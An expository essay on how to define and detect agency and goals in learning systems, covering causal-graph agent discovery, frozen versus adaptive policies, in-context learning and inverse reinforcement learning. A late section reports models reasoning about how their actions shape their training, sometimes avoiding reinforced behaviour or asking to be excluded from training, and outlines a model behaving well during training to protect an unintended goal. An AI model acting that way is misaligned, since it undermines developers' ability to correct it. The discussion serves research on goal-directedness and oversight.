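The central step of the proof starts with any decision that leads to something the agent values, perhaps through several intermediate variables. The experimenter makes each variable on the way copy the one before it, so that the agent gets 1 if it chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent chooses 1, because it always responds perfectly. The experimenter then reverses the last link, and the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow. If the experimenter instead disconnects the decision from everything after it, all choices are equally good, and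 the third assumption ensures that the agent doesn't switch without a reason.

Running the whole procedure would take a lot of time. In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, Zachary Kenton estimated that the time needed grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but to rule out an arrow the experimenter must also try every setting of the remaining variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each pair leaves 18 others, which have 262,144 possible settings. Faster methods exist, but they require further assumptions. In reply to doubts about practicality, co-author Tom Everitt said that the experiment only needs to be possible in principle, because its main value is in clarifying the concept of an agent. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it also means that the theorem offers little help to someone with a real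 system and limited resources.

### Is the theorem circular?

Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they adapt to changed consequences, then assume that the agents in the system adapt perfectly to every change. They may seem to have proved only that a search for adaptation will find perfect adapters. Their fourth assumption, that nothing but a decision adapts in the relevant way, adds to this suspicion, because the proof simply appeals to it to show that the procedure never mistakes anything else for a decision.

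The best reply is that the theorem is about a measuring procedure and was never meant to justify the definition. A proof that a mercury thermometer reads correctly has to assume that mercury expands when warmed, and nobody objects to that. The theorem's result also goes beyond its second assumption, that agents respond perfectly. That assumption doesn't specify which variables are decisions, what the agents value or how many of them there are, and the procedure works all of this out from experiments. The procedure can also fail when every agent responds perfectly, as it does when two agents share an aim.

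This reply is convincing as far as the theorem goes, but the assumption is still a problem for anyone studying an unfamiliar system. Suppose the cheese moves and the mouse still goes right. It may not want cheese, it may not have noticed the change, or it may be bad at learning. The theorem excludes the last two explanations by assumption, so a system's failure to adapt is good evidence that it lacks the goal only if we already know that it adapts well. Success is more informative, because a mouse that follows the cheese from side to side, and stops when its choices no longer matter, is unlikely to be doing this by accident.

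Kenton and colleagues themselves say that less is needed if one can tolerate some false positives. The procedure will still find a decision if:

- the model includes what the agent values, or a means to it;
- the agent cares about it enough for it to shape its behaviour;
- the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy; and
- the agent is in a position to respond to them.

None of these conditions requires perfection.

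Later work separates being an agent from being a good one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, meaning anything that yields a policy for each change in its environment. An agent is "robustly capable" if that policy is always the best one. The definition doesn't require an agent to adapt perfectly, but it also includes systems that never adapt, because a map can give the same policy for every change. The paper notes that its results hold equally for systems that aren't agents in the ordinary sense. A definition of agency has to require some adaptation, but not perfect adaptation.

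### Slow and imperfect agents

One option is to give up the sharp boundary and treat adaptation as a matter of degree, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues do in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They say that exact criteria for decisions and values are available only for ideal players. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterward, how many kinds of environmental change it can cope with, and how many different goals it could be given. They also borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. For example, a species may grow thicker fur over many generations, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat.

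The original procedure ignores how quickly an agent adapts, because the experimenter waits until behaviour has settled before recording the decision rule. By then, the model-free learner and the model-based learner have both stopped pressing the lever for worthless food, so the experimenter will credit both with a goal. The experimenter will not record the 16 useless presses that distinguish the model-free learner from the model-based one.

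Measuring how quickly they adapt would tell them apart. After the cheese moves, the mouse loses an average of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 pieces of cheese on each trip in the wrong direction. A mouse that needs 16 trips to switch loses 6.4 pieces on average, while one that switches immediately loses none. The dispute between the psychologists' standard and Kenton and colleagues' standard then becomes a question about how long an observer should wait for the mouse to adapt, though this measure doesn't settle how much loss is compatible with having a goal.

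### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a common reinforcement-learning design with two parts. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses these estimates to choose an action. In their model, the actor's goal is to get the highest estimate, and the critic's goal is to estimate accurately. The critic maximises −(R − Y)², where R is the reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action.

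Suppose the critic estimates 3 for going left and 5 for going right, so the actor goes right. The environment then changes so that going right brings a reward of only 1. The critic lowers its estimate for right to 1, and the actor goes left. But if an experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 3 and 5, the actor keeps going right however little reward it gets. So the critic responds directly to the environment, while the actor responds to it only through the critic's estimates. The terminal arrows form two separate groups, one linking the actor to the estimate it gets and the other linking the critic to its accuracy, so the method finds two agents.

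This result explains a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. A reasonable-looking diagram of the same learner could show the critic as its only agent. Read in the usual way, that diagram implied that the learner was not trying to influence its reward, which is plainly false of a reinforcement learner. The diagram was wrong because it left out the actor's decision. Even in the corrected diagram, though, neither agent values reward for its own sake. The critic aims for an accurate estimate and the actor aims for a high one. They pursue reward only together, so a learner can apparently have a goal that none of its parts has.

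If one leaves the critic out of the model, the method finds a single agent that values reward, which Kenton and colleagues accept as an accurate but less detailed description. Roman Leventov, in a critique of their work on the forum LessWrong, prefers a diagram with a single agent because he works from a textbook version of the algorithm and treats the critic as part of how the actor makes its decisions. Kenton said on the forum that he expected the presence of agency, but not the exact number of agents, to stay the same under such changes in detail.

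### A recommender and its users

Systems that recommend videos or news may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and other colleagues discussed a possible remedy in which engineers would reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In a diagram of this design, a recommendation can change the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. They concluded that the system would therefore have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

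Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model of the user comes from, which the diagram doesn't show. Engineers would usually train it on the clicks of past users, whose opinions had already shifted in response to recommendations. Suppose watching one conspiracy video makes people click on more of them. The training data will then contain many such clicks, the model will predict more of them, and the system will recommend conspiracy videos. If people reacted differently, the data, the model and the recommendations would all differ. In the fuller graph, arrows lead from how opinions respond to recommendations, through how the system predicts clicks, to the system's policy.

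Kenton and colleagues say the system can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way, since it adapts to how its recommendations affect them. The graph shows that the policy depends on how people are influenced, which is reason enough to doubt that the design is safe. The claim that the system has a goal of influencing people is less convincing, because if an experimenter kept the model of the user fixed, the system would no longer respond to changes in how opinions shift. It pursues predicted clicks, and the predictions happen to preserve the effects of earlier influence. If engineers obtained the model in some other way, as Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind, the arrow might not exist.

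Kenton and colleagues conclude that, in general, one can trust the simpler diagrams only if nothing except the agents' decision rules adapts to changes elsewhere.

### Shared aims and indirect influence

Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which the first assumption fails and their procedure gives the wrong answer. In one, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from the person's actions. Both have the same goal, so terminal arrows connect the decisions of both to a single value, and the procedure counts the pair as one agent.

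This is hard to fix because the procedure is often right to combine decisions that serve the same end. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, an agent makes two decisions in a row, either of which a human may override, and the procedure correctly assigns both to the same agent. A person and a faithful assistant can look just like one person making two decisions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help. It is a weaker version of the requirement that an agent remember its earlier decisions and what it knew when it made them.

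In the other kind of case, an agent benefits from its decision rule but not from the decision itself. An example is a diner whose employer pays the bill. The tip comes after the meal and can't improve it, but if the waiter knows that this diner tips only for good service, the service will be better. The diner's rule affects the meal through the waiter's rule. Under the second assumption, the diner must take the waiter's rule as given, so no tip makes any difference to the diner. The procedure therefore doesn't identify tipping as a decision or the meal as something the diner values.

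*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same kind of graph for agents that do choose their rule for its effects. In Newcomb's problem, you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Under causal decision theory, you should consider what your action causes. Your action can't change what is already in the closed box, so you should take both. Under functional decision theory, you should choose the best decision rule. The prediction depends on your rule, so you should take only the closed box. People who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, and people who take only the closed box get $990,000.

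In the graph, causal decision theory sets D and functional decision theory sets D̃. An agent that follows functional decision theory violates Kenton and colleagues' second assumption, but it is surely still an agent, and it responds to more of the consequences of being the way it is than one that follows causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face problems involving these consequences more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect the systems' code.

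### Which changes count as changes of policy?

The definition requires distinguishing a policy from what happens while a system follows it. Ryan Carey, in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary, objected that an observer has no basis for making this distinction in a physical system. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt answered that repeated trials provide a natural division. Whatever happens within one trial is an ordinary variable, and whatever stays the same across trials is a mechanism. He said the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so any agency it has comes from evolution.

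Leventov disputes the division that Kenton and colleagues make between events and rules. An agent can change its policy after a single event. A mouse might go left once, find a trap and never go left again. The trap is an event in one trial, but it changes the mouse's rule for all later trials. Other agents who know this can happen can take it into account when choosing their own policies, and a graph that keeps events separate from rules will leave that out.

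Language models make the problem more pressing, because they can learn from their prompt while their weights stay fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that learn this way with agents that don't adapt. In one example, by the last task in a series, the agents that learned from their prompt submitted an answer immediately on every attempt, while the others always looked things up first. The policy of the agents that learned changed if "policy" means how an agent handles a task given what it has seen so far, but not if it means the whole mapping from prompts to actions.

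## Whether the goal belongs to the learning process or to the trained policy

What counts as a change of policy matters in practice because engineers usually stop updating a system before anyone uses it. According to the four-step argument, a learner has a goal because it acts, observes the result and adjusts. Once updates stop, the system still acts but no longer adjusts.

Suppose the mouse on the ice is a robot that has learned to go right, and its engineers then switch off the learning. While the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the robot gets it on 70% of its trips. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the robot's success rate falls to 30%. A robot that was still learning would start going left and return to 70%, but the frozen one keeps going right and stays at 30%.

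Letting the robot see the cheese solves only part of the problem. Suppose it trained with the cheese visible, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and learned to head for it, succeeding 75% of the time on either side. If the ice then becomes so slippery that the robot ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for three times in four, it still heads for the cheese but succeeds only 25% of the time. A robot that was still learning would learn to head away from the cheese and get back to 75%. So a frozen policy can respond to what it observes without responding to a change in the effects of its actions.

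### Counting the process that made it

Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they respond to changes in what their actions do. They count the training process as an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but say that the frozen policy generally isn't one. Similarly, they say a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

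This may seem to count too many things as agents. For example, the makers of a spoon would have shaped it differently if soup behaved differently. The rock in the pipe isn't an agent, but if a plumber had chosen it to fit, the plumber and the rock together would have adapted to a wider pipe.

These cases are weak objections, because the spoon and the rock still aren't agents by themselves, and the maker and the plumber were agents already. An experimenter can check where the adaptation comes from by changing something without telling the designers. If the thermostat's designers don't know that someone has rewired the heater, they will build the same thermostat as before. But if the robot's engineers don't know that someone has changed the ice, and they run the same training program again, they can get a different policy. The training adapts even though nobody involved understands what changed,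 which is a reason to attribute a goal to the training itself, but to attribute the thermostat's goal to its designers.

People also play a part in machine learning, by changing training methods that fail and trying again. The forum post *Reward is the optimization target* identifies the researchers who build learning systems as the agents that maximise reward. A training run can adapt to some changes that a frozen policy can't, and a research team can adapt to still more. Anyone who says "the system" has a goal therefore needs to say whether it includes the training run or the team.

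The objection is stronger in the case of natural selection. If pumping blood had had different effects, animals would have evolved different hearts. A heart together with natural selection therefore seems to meet the definition, and there is no designer to whom we could attribute the agency instead. Kenton and colleagues could accept this result, as Everitt did when he traced the agency of a reflex to evolution. Or they could require faster adaptation, but any threshold they chose would be somewhat arbitrary.

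### A goal left over from training

Butlin considers the view that agents are the systems that can still learn to act for the sake of later effects. On that view, a reinforcement learner is an agent before its training begins and stops being one when engineers freeze it. He finds this somewhat attractive but prefers to start from actions. On his account, an output is an action if the system produces it because of a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. The frozen robot still goes right because going right led to cheese during training, so it still acts. A new learner's first moves are often random and are not yet actions. It becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

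Butlin therefore disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about both the beginning and the end of training. On its first day, the robot moves at random but is set up to adapt, so Kenton and colleagues consider it an agent, while Butlin does not yet. Once training ends and the robot's policy is frozen, Butlin considers it an agent, but Kenton and colleagues generally do not.

One of Butlin's reasons is that a history of learning sets the standard by which an action succeeds or fails, and freezing a system doesn't erase that history. Another is that some of an agent's outputs are not actions, so a theory of agency needs an account of action. The second reason supports starting from actions, but it doesn't show that past learning is what makes an output an action.

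Judged by its history, the frozen robot makes a mistake when it still turns right once the cheese has moved, like the two-door learner whose button no longer works. But anyone who assumes the robot has the goal of getting cheese, and so predicts that it will follow the cheese, will be wrong. People who rely on a system after its training usually need to predict its behavior more than they need to explain it.

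### What to call a trained policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning commonly call a trained policy an "agent". Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, objects that this assumes what needs to be shown, as if a detective called one of the suspects "the criminal". The convention is no evidence that these policies have goals, because researchers were already using the word in 1995, before anyone could have studied what reinforcement learning does to today's large networks. Turner would call a policy agentic if it chose its actions by planning towards an internally represented goal, such as a large number of diamonds, but one would first have to find out how the policy works.

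Turner also reviews the evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce such policies, and finds most of it weak. One piece of evidence resembles the four-step argument. In many methods, the policy's current behaviour affects the data it will learn from, which might lead it to build on its own behaviour over time. Turner calls this idea vague and does not count it as strong evidence. Reinforcement learning can also teach things that nobody can demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but this may only mean that trainers can give feedback in more situations. Turner finds some support in the fact that animals seem to learn similarly and that some humans pursue goals. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning can lead a network to combine its existing abilities to pursue goals, but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

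Turner's standard can conflict with the one based on adaptation. Suppose the frozen robot contains a fixed model of the room, and before each trip it calculates that it has a 0.70 chance of getting cheese if it goes right and a 0.30 chance if it goes left. It is agentic by Turner's standard because it plans to get cheese. But nothing can update its model, so it doesn't adapt when the cheese moves: it does the same calculation and goes right again.

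Commenters on Turner's post disagreed about the word "agent". One preferred to keep it and correct its misleading associations, because changing a standard term takes a lot of effort. Another called it a "type error" to apply the word to a policy, which is only a mapping from observations to actions. On this view, the system that acts is the one that runs the mapping repeatedly, with its inputs and outputs connected to an environment. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the system has a goal. The robot is a system of this kind, and it still goes to the right even after the cheese has moved.

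In a longer reply, one writer accepts part of Turner's argument but thinks it goes too far. The writer defines an agent as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal and carries out the plan. Reinforcement learning as a whole can fit this definition, because the system learns about the environment during training, the policy is its plan, and running the policy carries out the plan. On this view, a frozen policy is a plan and need not be able to make new plans. The writer thinks online learning strengthens the case for counting the whole system as an agent, while separating training from use weakens that case, though it is "not completely gone". Even an online learner may fail to qualify if its learning method copes badly with new situations.

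*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. If learning is a search for a solution, it makes sense to freeze the policy once the search succeeds and to treat the policy as what matters. But if learning is adaptation, freezing the policy removes the ability to adapt, which is what researchers should be studying.

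The table compares three of these positions on four kinds of system. The entries for a policy that adapts within an episode follow from the definitions, as does the last entry for the supervised copy.

| System | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin | Reply to Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learner | Agent | Agent once it has learned to act for later effects | Strongest case |
| Frozen policy | Generally not an agent | Still an agent | Not necessarily an agent |
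| Frozen policy that adapts within an episode | Depends on what counts as its policy | Agent if its training was sensitive to later effects | Agent if it learns and plans well enough |
| Supervised copy of a frozen policy | Generally not an agent | Not an agent | Not necessarily an agent |

### Learning with fixed weights

A system can adapt even if its policy never changes. Suppose there is no ice, and an episode consists of ten trips. At the start, someone puts the cheese on a randomly chosen side and leaves it there. A policy that always goes right gets either ten pieces of cheese or none, an average of five. Another policy goes right on the first trip, then repeats any move that found cheese and switches after any move that didn't. It gets ten pieces if the cheese is on the right and nine if it is on the left, an average of 9.5. If someone moves the cheese partway through, this policy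 misses once and then goes to the new side. Its rule is the same on every trip, and only its record of what has happened changes.

A neural network can learn such a rule if it has some memory or if its input includes earlier moves and results. Engineers train it on many episodes with the cheese in different places. Always going right doesn't work well overall, so training favours weights that make the next move depend on earlier results. After the engineers freeze the weights, the network still learns where the cheese is in each new episode. Researchers call this in-context learning.

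In an early demonstration, Dasgupta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on many small causal systems (*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The network could then experiment on a new system and use the results to choose well, with its weights fixed throughout.

Supervised learning can produce this ability too. Laskin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded all of a reinforcement learner's training, including its early failures, and trained a second network to predict each action from what came before it. The second network improved at tasks as it went along, without any change to its weights, and needed less experience than the learner it had copied. The cheese example suggests how this could happen. If a learner tries one side and then goes wherever it found cheese, the result of its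 first trip is the best clue to its second move, so a network has to use earlier results to predict the learner's moves well.

A supervised network that copies only the finished "go right" policy will go right, but one that copies the course of learning may be able to learn in new episodes. The table's supervised copy is the first kind, while a network like Laskin and colleagues' belongs with the policies that adapt within an episode.

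The forum post *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's in-context RL paper* argues that reinforcement learning in context is the wrong way to interpret the experiments. One alternative is that the network recognises a familiar kind of task and reproduces the progress that learners usually make on it. Tasks unlike those in training are a better test of learning in context. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning on recorded experience, which they randomly transformed to make the tasks more varied. Their networks then learned in context on quite different robot-control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. This is harder to explain as recognising a familiar task.

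Language-model agents now adapt over much longer tasks. *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* (2026) describes a model that plans, acts, evaluates the results and then its approach, and changes strategy if the approach isn't working. A task can involve thousands of calls to outside software. The description doesn't show how well the model copes when its actions start to have different effects. An experimenter could test this by changing a command partway through a task, so that it deletes a file instead of saving it, and checking whether the model stops using the command.

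Anyone who counts an ordinary Q-learner as adaptive should also count a policy that learns in context as adaptive, even though the policy stores what it has learned somewhere other than its network's weights. One could object that the policy's complete mapping from everything it has seen to its next move never changes. But this is also true of the Q-learner if we treat its whole life as one long episode, because its estimates change while its rules for updating them and choosing actions stay the same.

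When the episode ends, the network usually loses what it has learned and starts again by going right, but it could still have a goal. A person who can no longer form lasting memories still wants things, and if you tell them that the shop has moved, they can walk the other way until they forget.

A more serious limit is that the network may adapt only to the kinds of change its training prepared it for. If the cheese became poisonous, the policy in the ten-trip example would keep following it from side to side, whereas a learner whose reward fell when it ate the cheese would eventually stop.

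### When the policy's goal differs from the training's

If a training process and the policy it produces can both have goals, the two goals may differ. Suppose the cheese always lay under a lamp during training. A policy that learned to follow the lamp would have earned as much reward as one that learned to follow the cheese, so training would not have favoured either. If someone then puts the lamp and the cheese on opposite sides, a lamp-following policy will go to the lamp. It will keep doing so if it is frozen, but with further training it would lose reward and learn to go to the cheese.

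By the adaptation test, the training process in this example pursues cheese. A policy that learned in context where the lamp was and followed the lamp whenever it moved would have its own goal of reaching the lamp. Training can correct this mismatch while learning continues, but freezing the policy makes the mismatch permanent.

Correction may also fail if a policy with a goal of its own can influence its training. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a later model in the GLM series sometimes reasons about how its actions will affect future models. Højmark and Newman, of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noticed this in transcripts of standard tests. Nobody had asked the model to think about training, and the tests didn't mention it. In some cases, GLM-5.3 reasoned that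 if it did something its developers wouldn't want, training might reinforce the behaviour.

In these examples, the model seemed to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting. But the same kind of reasoning could help a model protect a goal its developers didn't intend. It could behave well throughout training so that the updates didn't change its goal, and pursue that goal afterwards.

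Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from reasoning about how to get reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had seen something related in its own models. By the end of one kind of training, the models' reasoning about tests and rewards was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

The GLM-5.3 transcripts show that a model can treat a training update as one of the consequences of its actions, at least in what it writes. They don't show that it has one stable goal that it protects across situations, or that this reasoning ever changed the result of a training run. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, and the transcripts come from tests, though the model sometimes believed it was in training. OpenAI has since reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes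 avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its outputs to be left out of training. At other times it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

To find out whether such reasoning protects itself, researchers would need to know why it becomes more or less common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. An experimenter could also vary whether a model's outputs affect its later training, make sure the model knows, and compare its behavior in the two cases. A difference between the two cases would be evidence that the policy itself was trying to influence what it would become.

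## What experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals

Even if a system clearly has a goal, an observer may be unable to tell what the goal is. Suppose cheese is behind one of two doors, A and B, and a mouse opens A. The mouse may want the cheese and think it is behind A, or it may want to avoid the cheese and think it is behind B.

Let p be the probability that the mouse gives to the cheese being behind A, and let u be what finding the cheese is worth to it. Opening A is worth pu and opening B is worth (1 − p)u, so the mouse prefers A by (2p − 1)u. This difference is 0.8 both when p is 0.9 and u is 1 and when p is 0.1 and u is −1. The choice of A shows only that 2p − 1 and u have the same sign, and seeing the mouse open A a hundred more times wouldn't show whether both are positive or both are negative. An observer who already knew either what the mouse believed or what it wanted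 could work out the other.

### Preferences and mistakes

The mouse may also be bad at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases and mistakes. They show that an observer who knows the environment and the agent's whole policy still can't work out the reward function without further assumptions. Every reward function fits, because the planner could ignore it and produce the observed policy anyway.

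Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Here are three explanations of a mouse that always opens A:

- Nothing is rewarding to the mouse, and its planner always produces "open A".
- Opening A has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
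- Opening A has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to work out the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. These three explanations add only a few lines to the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that reasonable explanations are longer, and leave this claim as a conjecture.

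The argument about reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the reward in any reasonable explanation and add a step to the planner that reverses whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel out and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that is good at getting what it wants from one that wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it.

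Program length depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest, but that would assume the answer. Observing more environments wouldn't help either, since a planner can be wrong in all of them. The observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is. People make such assumptions whenever they guess what someone else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share these assumptions because their guesses often agree.

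### Finding the goal when the beliefs are known

Observers often assume that an agent knows how its environment works and acts optimally. They then look for rewards that would make its behaviour optimal, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

Observing an agent in a single environment rarely settles what its goals are. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes a shortest route through a maze to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on the agent's route, has a smaller reward. An experimenter can test this by building a maze in which x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent goes to y and stays there, y must be rewarding too.

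Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can find the agent's reward as precisely as desired, provided the reward depends only on which state the agent arrives in. In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Its choice shows which it prefers. Each experiment can test many pairs at once, so it halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.

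In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in some other state for good and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Suppose cheese is best, with a value of 1, and an empty box is worst, with a value of 0. The experimenter wants to know the value of nuts. If the mouse prefers a 50% chance of cheese to the nuts, but prefers the nuts to a 25% chance of cheese, the nuts are worth between 0.25 and 0.5. The next gamble would offer a 37.5% chance of cheese. Ten choices narrow the value to within a thousandth. Since the experimenter can run these tests on all the states at once, 1,000 states take about 30 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten for the gambles.

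Experiments can't determine the zero point or scale of an agent's rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. If a reward is only a notation for a goal, as Abel and Ho hold, these changes make no difference to the goal. Experimenters also can't rule out that all states are equally rewarding, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might behave in any way, including the way a mouse that loves cheese would.

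Most experimenters have much less control. Amin and Singh also simulated agents on a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could only put up walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average. Amin and Singh recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

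The assumption of optimal behaviour matters more than the number of mazes. If an agent reliably did the opposite of what its reward favoured, the procedure would not detect the problem, and the experimenter would conclude that the agent preferred the empty box. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built from language models. For them to hold, the agents would have to observe everything relevant and adjust perfectly to each new environment.

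### Different rewards, same behaviour

Experiments reveal less about the reward if it can also depend on which state the agent came from. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Engineers use this method, potential-based reward shaping, to give learners useful feedback earlier.

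In the earlier game with two doors, going right was worth 9 and going left was worth 1. Suppose the room with the button has a potential of 5, and the start and end of the game have a potential of 0. The reward for the right door rises from 0 to 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for the button falls from 10 to 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. Going right is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and going left is still worth 1.

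If the start has a potential of 2 as well, going right is worth 7 and going left is worth −1, so right is still better by 8. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the actions' order doesn't change.

With the first set of potentials, the learner gets 4.5 for entering the room, as if being there were good in itself. Yet it would make the same choices as a learner with the original reward, however an experimenter rearranged the doors and rooms. The experimenter could tell them apart by changing the discount factor. If only immediate reward counted, the learner with the original reward would go left, for 1 instead of 0, and the learner with the shaped reward would go right, for 4.5 instead of 1.

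Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. They prove that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, an observer can recover it, up to an added constant, by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, which set how much the agent values future rewards. The randomness helps because how often an agent picks the worse option indicates how much worse it is. But an experimenter can seldom change the discount factor of an animal or a finished AI system.

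### Finding the beliefs when the goal is known

Psychologists can often be fairly sure that a hungry rat wants food, and they want to know what it believes about a lever. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an observer who knows an agent's goal can infer a causal model of its environment from its choices, provided the agent does well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

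The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a machine drops cheese behind door A or door B, and a lamp may affect which. The experimenter turns on the lamp and wants to know the probability p that the mouse assigns to the cheese being behind A. If the mouse opens A, the experimenter learns only that p is at least one half. To learn more, the experimenter makes B more attractive by letting the machine work as usual with probability q and otherwise putting the cheese behind B. The mouse knows q.

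Opening A now gets the cheese with probability qp, and opening B gets it with probability 1 − qp, so as q falls, the mouse should switch from A to B once qp drops below ½. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the test with the lamp off. If the mouse now switches at q = 0.833, p is 0.6, so the lamp affects where the cheese goes. If the lamp had merely happened to be on when the machine favoured A, switching it by hand would have made no difference.

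With more variables, the experimenter sets all but one and uses the same method to find out how that one depends on the rest. Repeating this for each variable recovers the causal graph and its probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's success. The recovered model is exactly right if the agent's choices are always optimal, and if they fall slightly short, its errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall.

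The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the agent can adapt to changes in every relevant variable and that its choice doesn't affect the variables that determine its success. The mouse's choice meets the second condition because opening a door doesn't move the cheese, but in most reinforcement learning the agent's actions do affect those variables. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but never its average. The agent is told about each change, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and so takes at least as much knowledge.

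### Agents that act over many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment. This time the agent is given different goals in the same environment. It can see the environment's state and get from any state to any other. Its goals have up to n steps, and it achieves each almost as often as the best possible agent would.

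The observer learns from how the agent handles either-or goals. Suppose a robot on ice moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.75. The observer asks it to choose between two goals, at most k successes or more than k, and then try to go right 100 times. The robot should choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. A capable robot switches when k is around 75, so the observer can use the switching point to estimate how slippery the ice is.

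For a true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here δ is the largest share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses on any of the goals. If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 for goals with 101 steps and about 0.0065 for goals with 10,001 steps. Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so one can't infer anything about them from its choices.

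An agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle changes to its environment. If a light and a fan always come on together, a robot can pursue any goal in that room without knowing whether one causes the other, but it needs to know this once somebody disconnects one of them.

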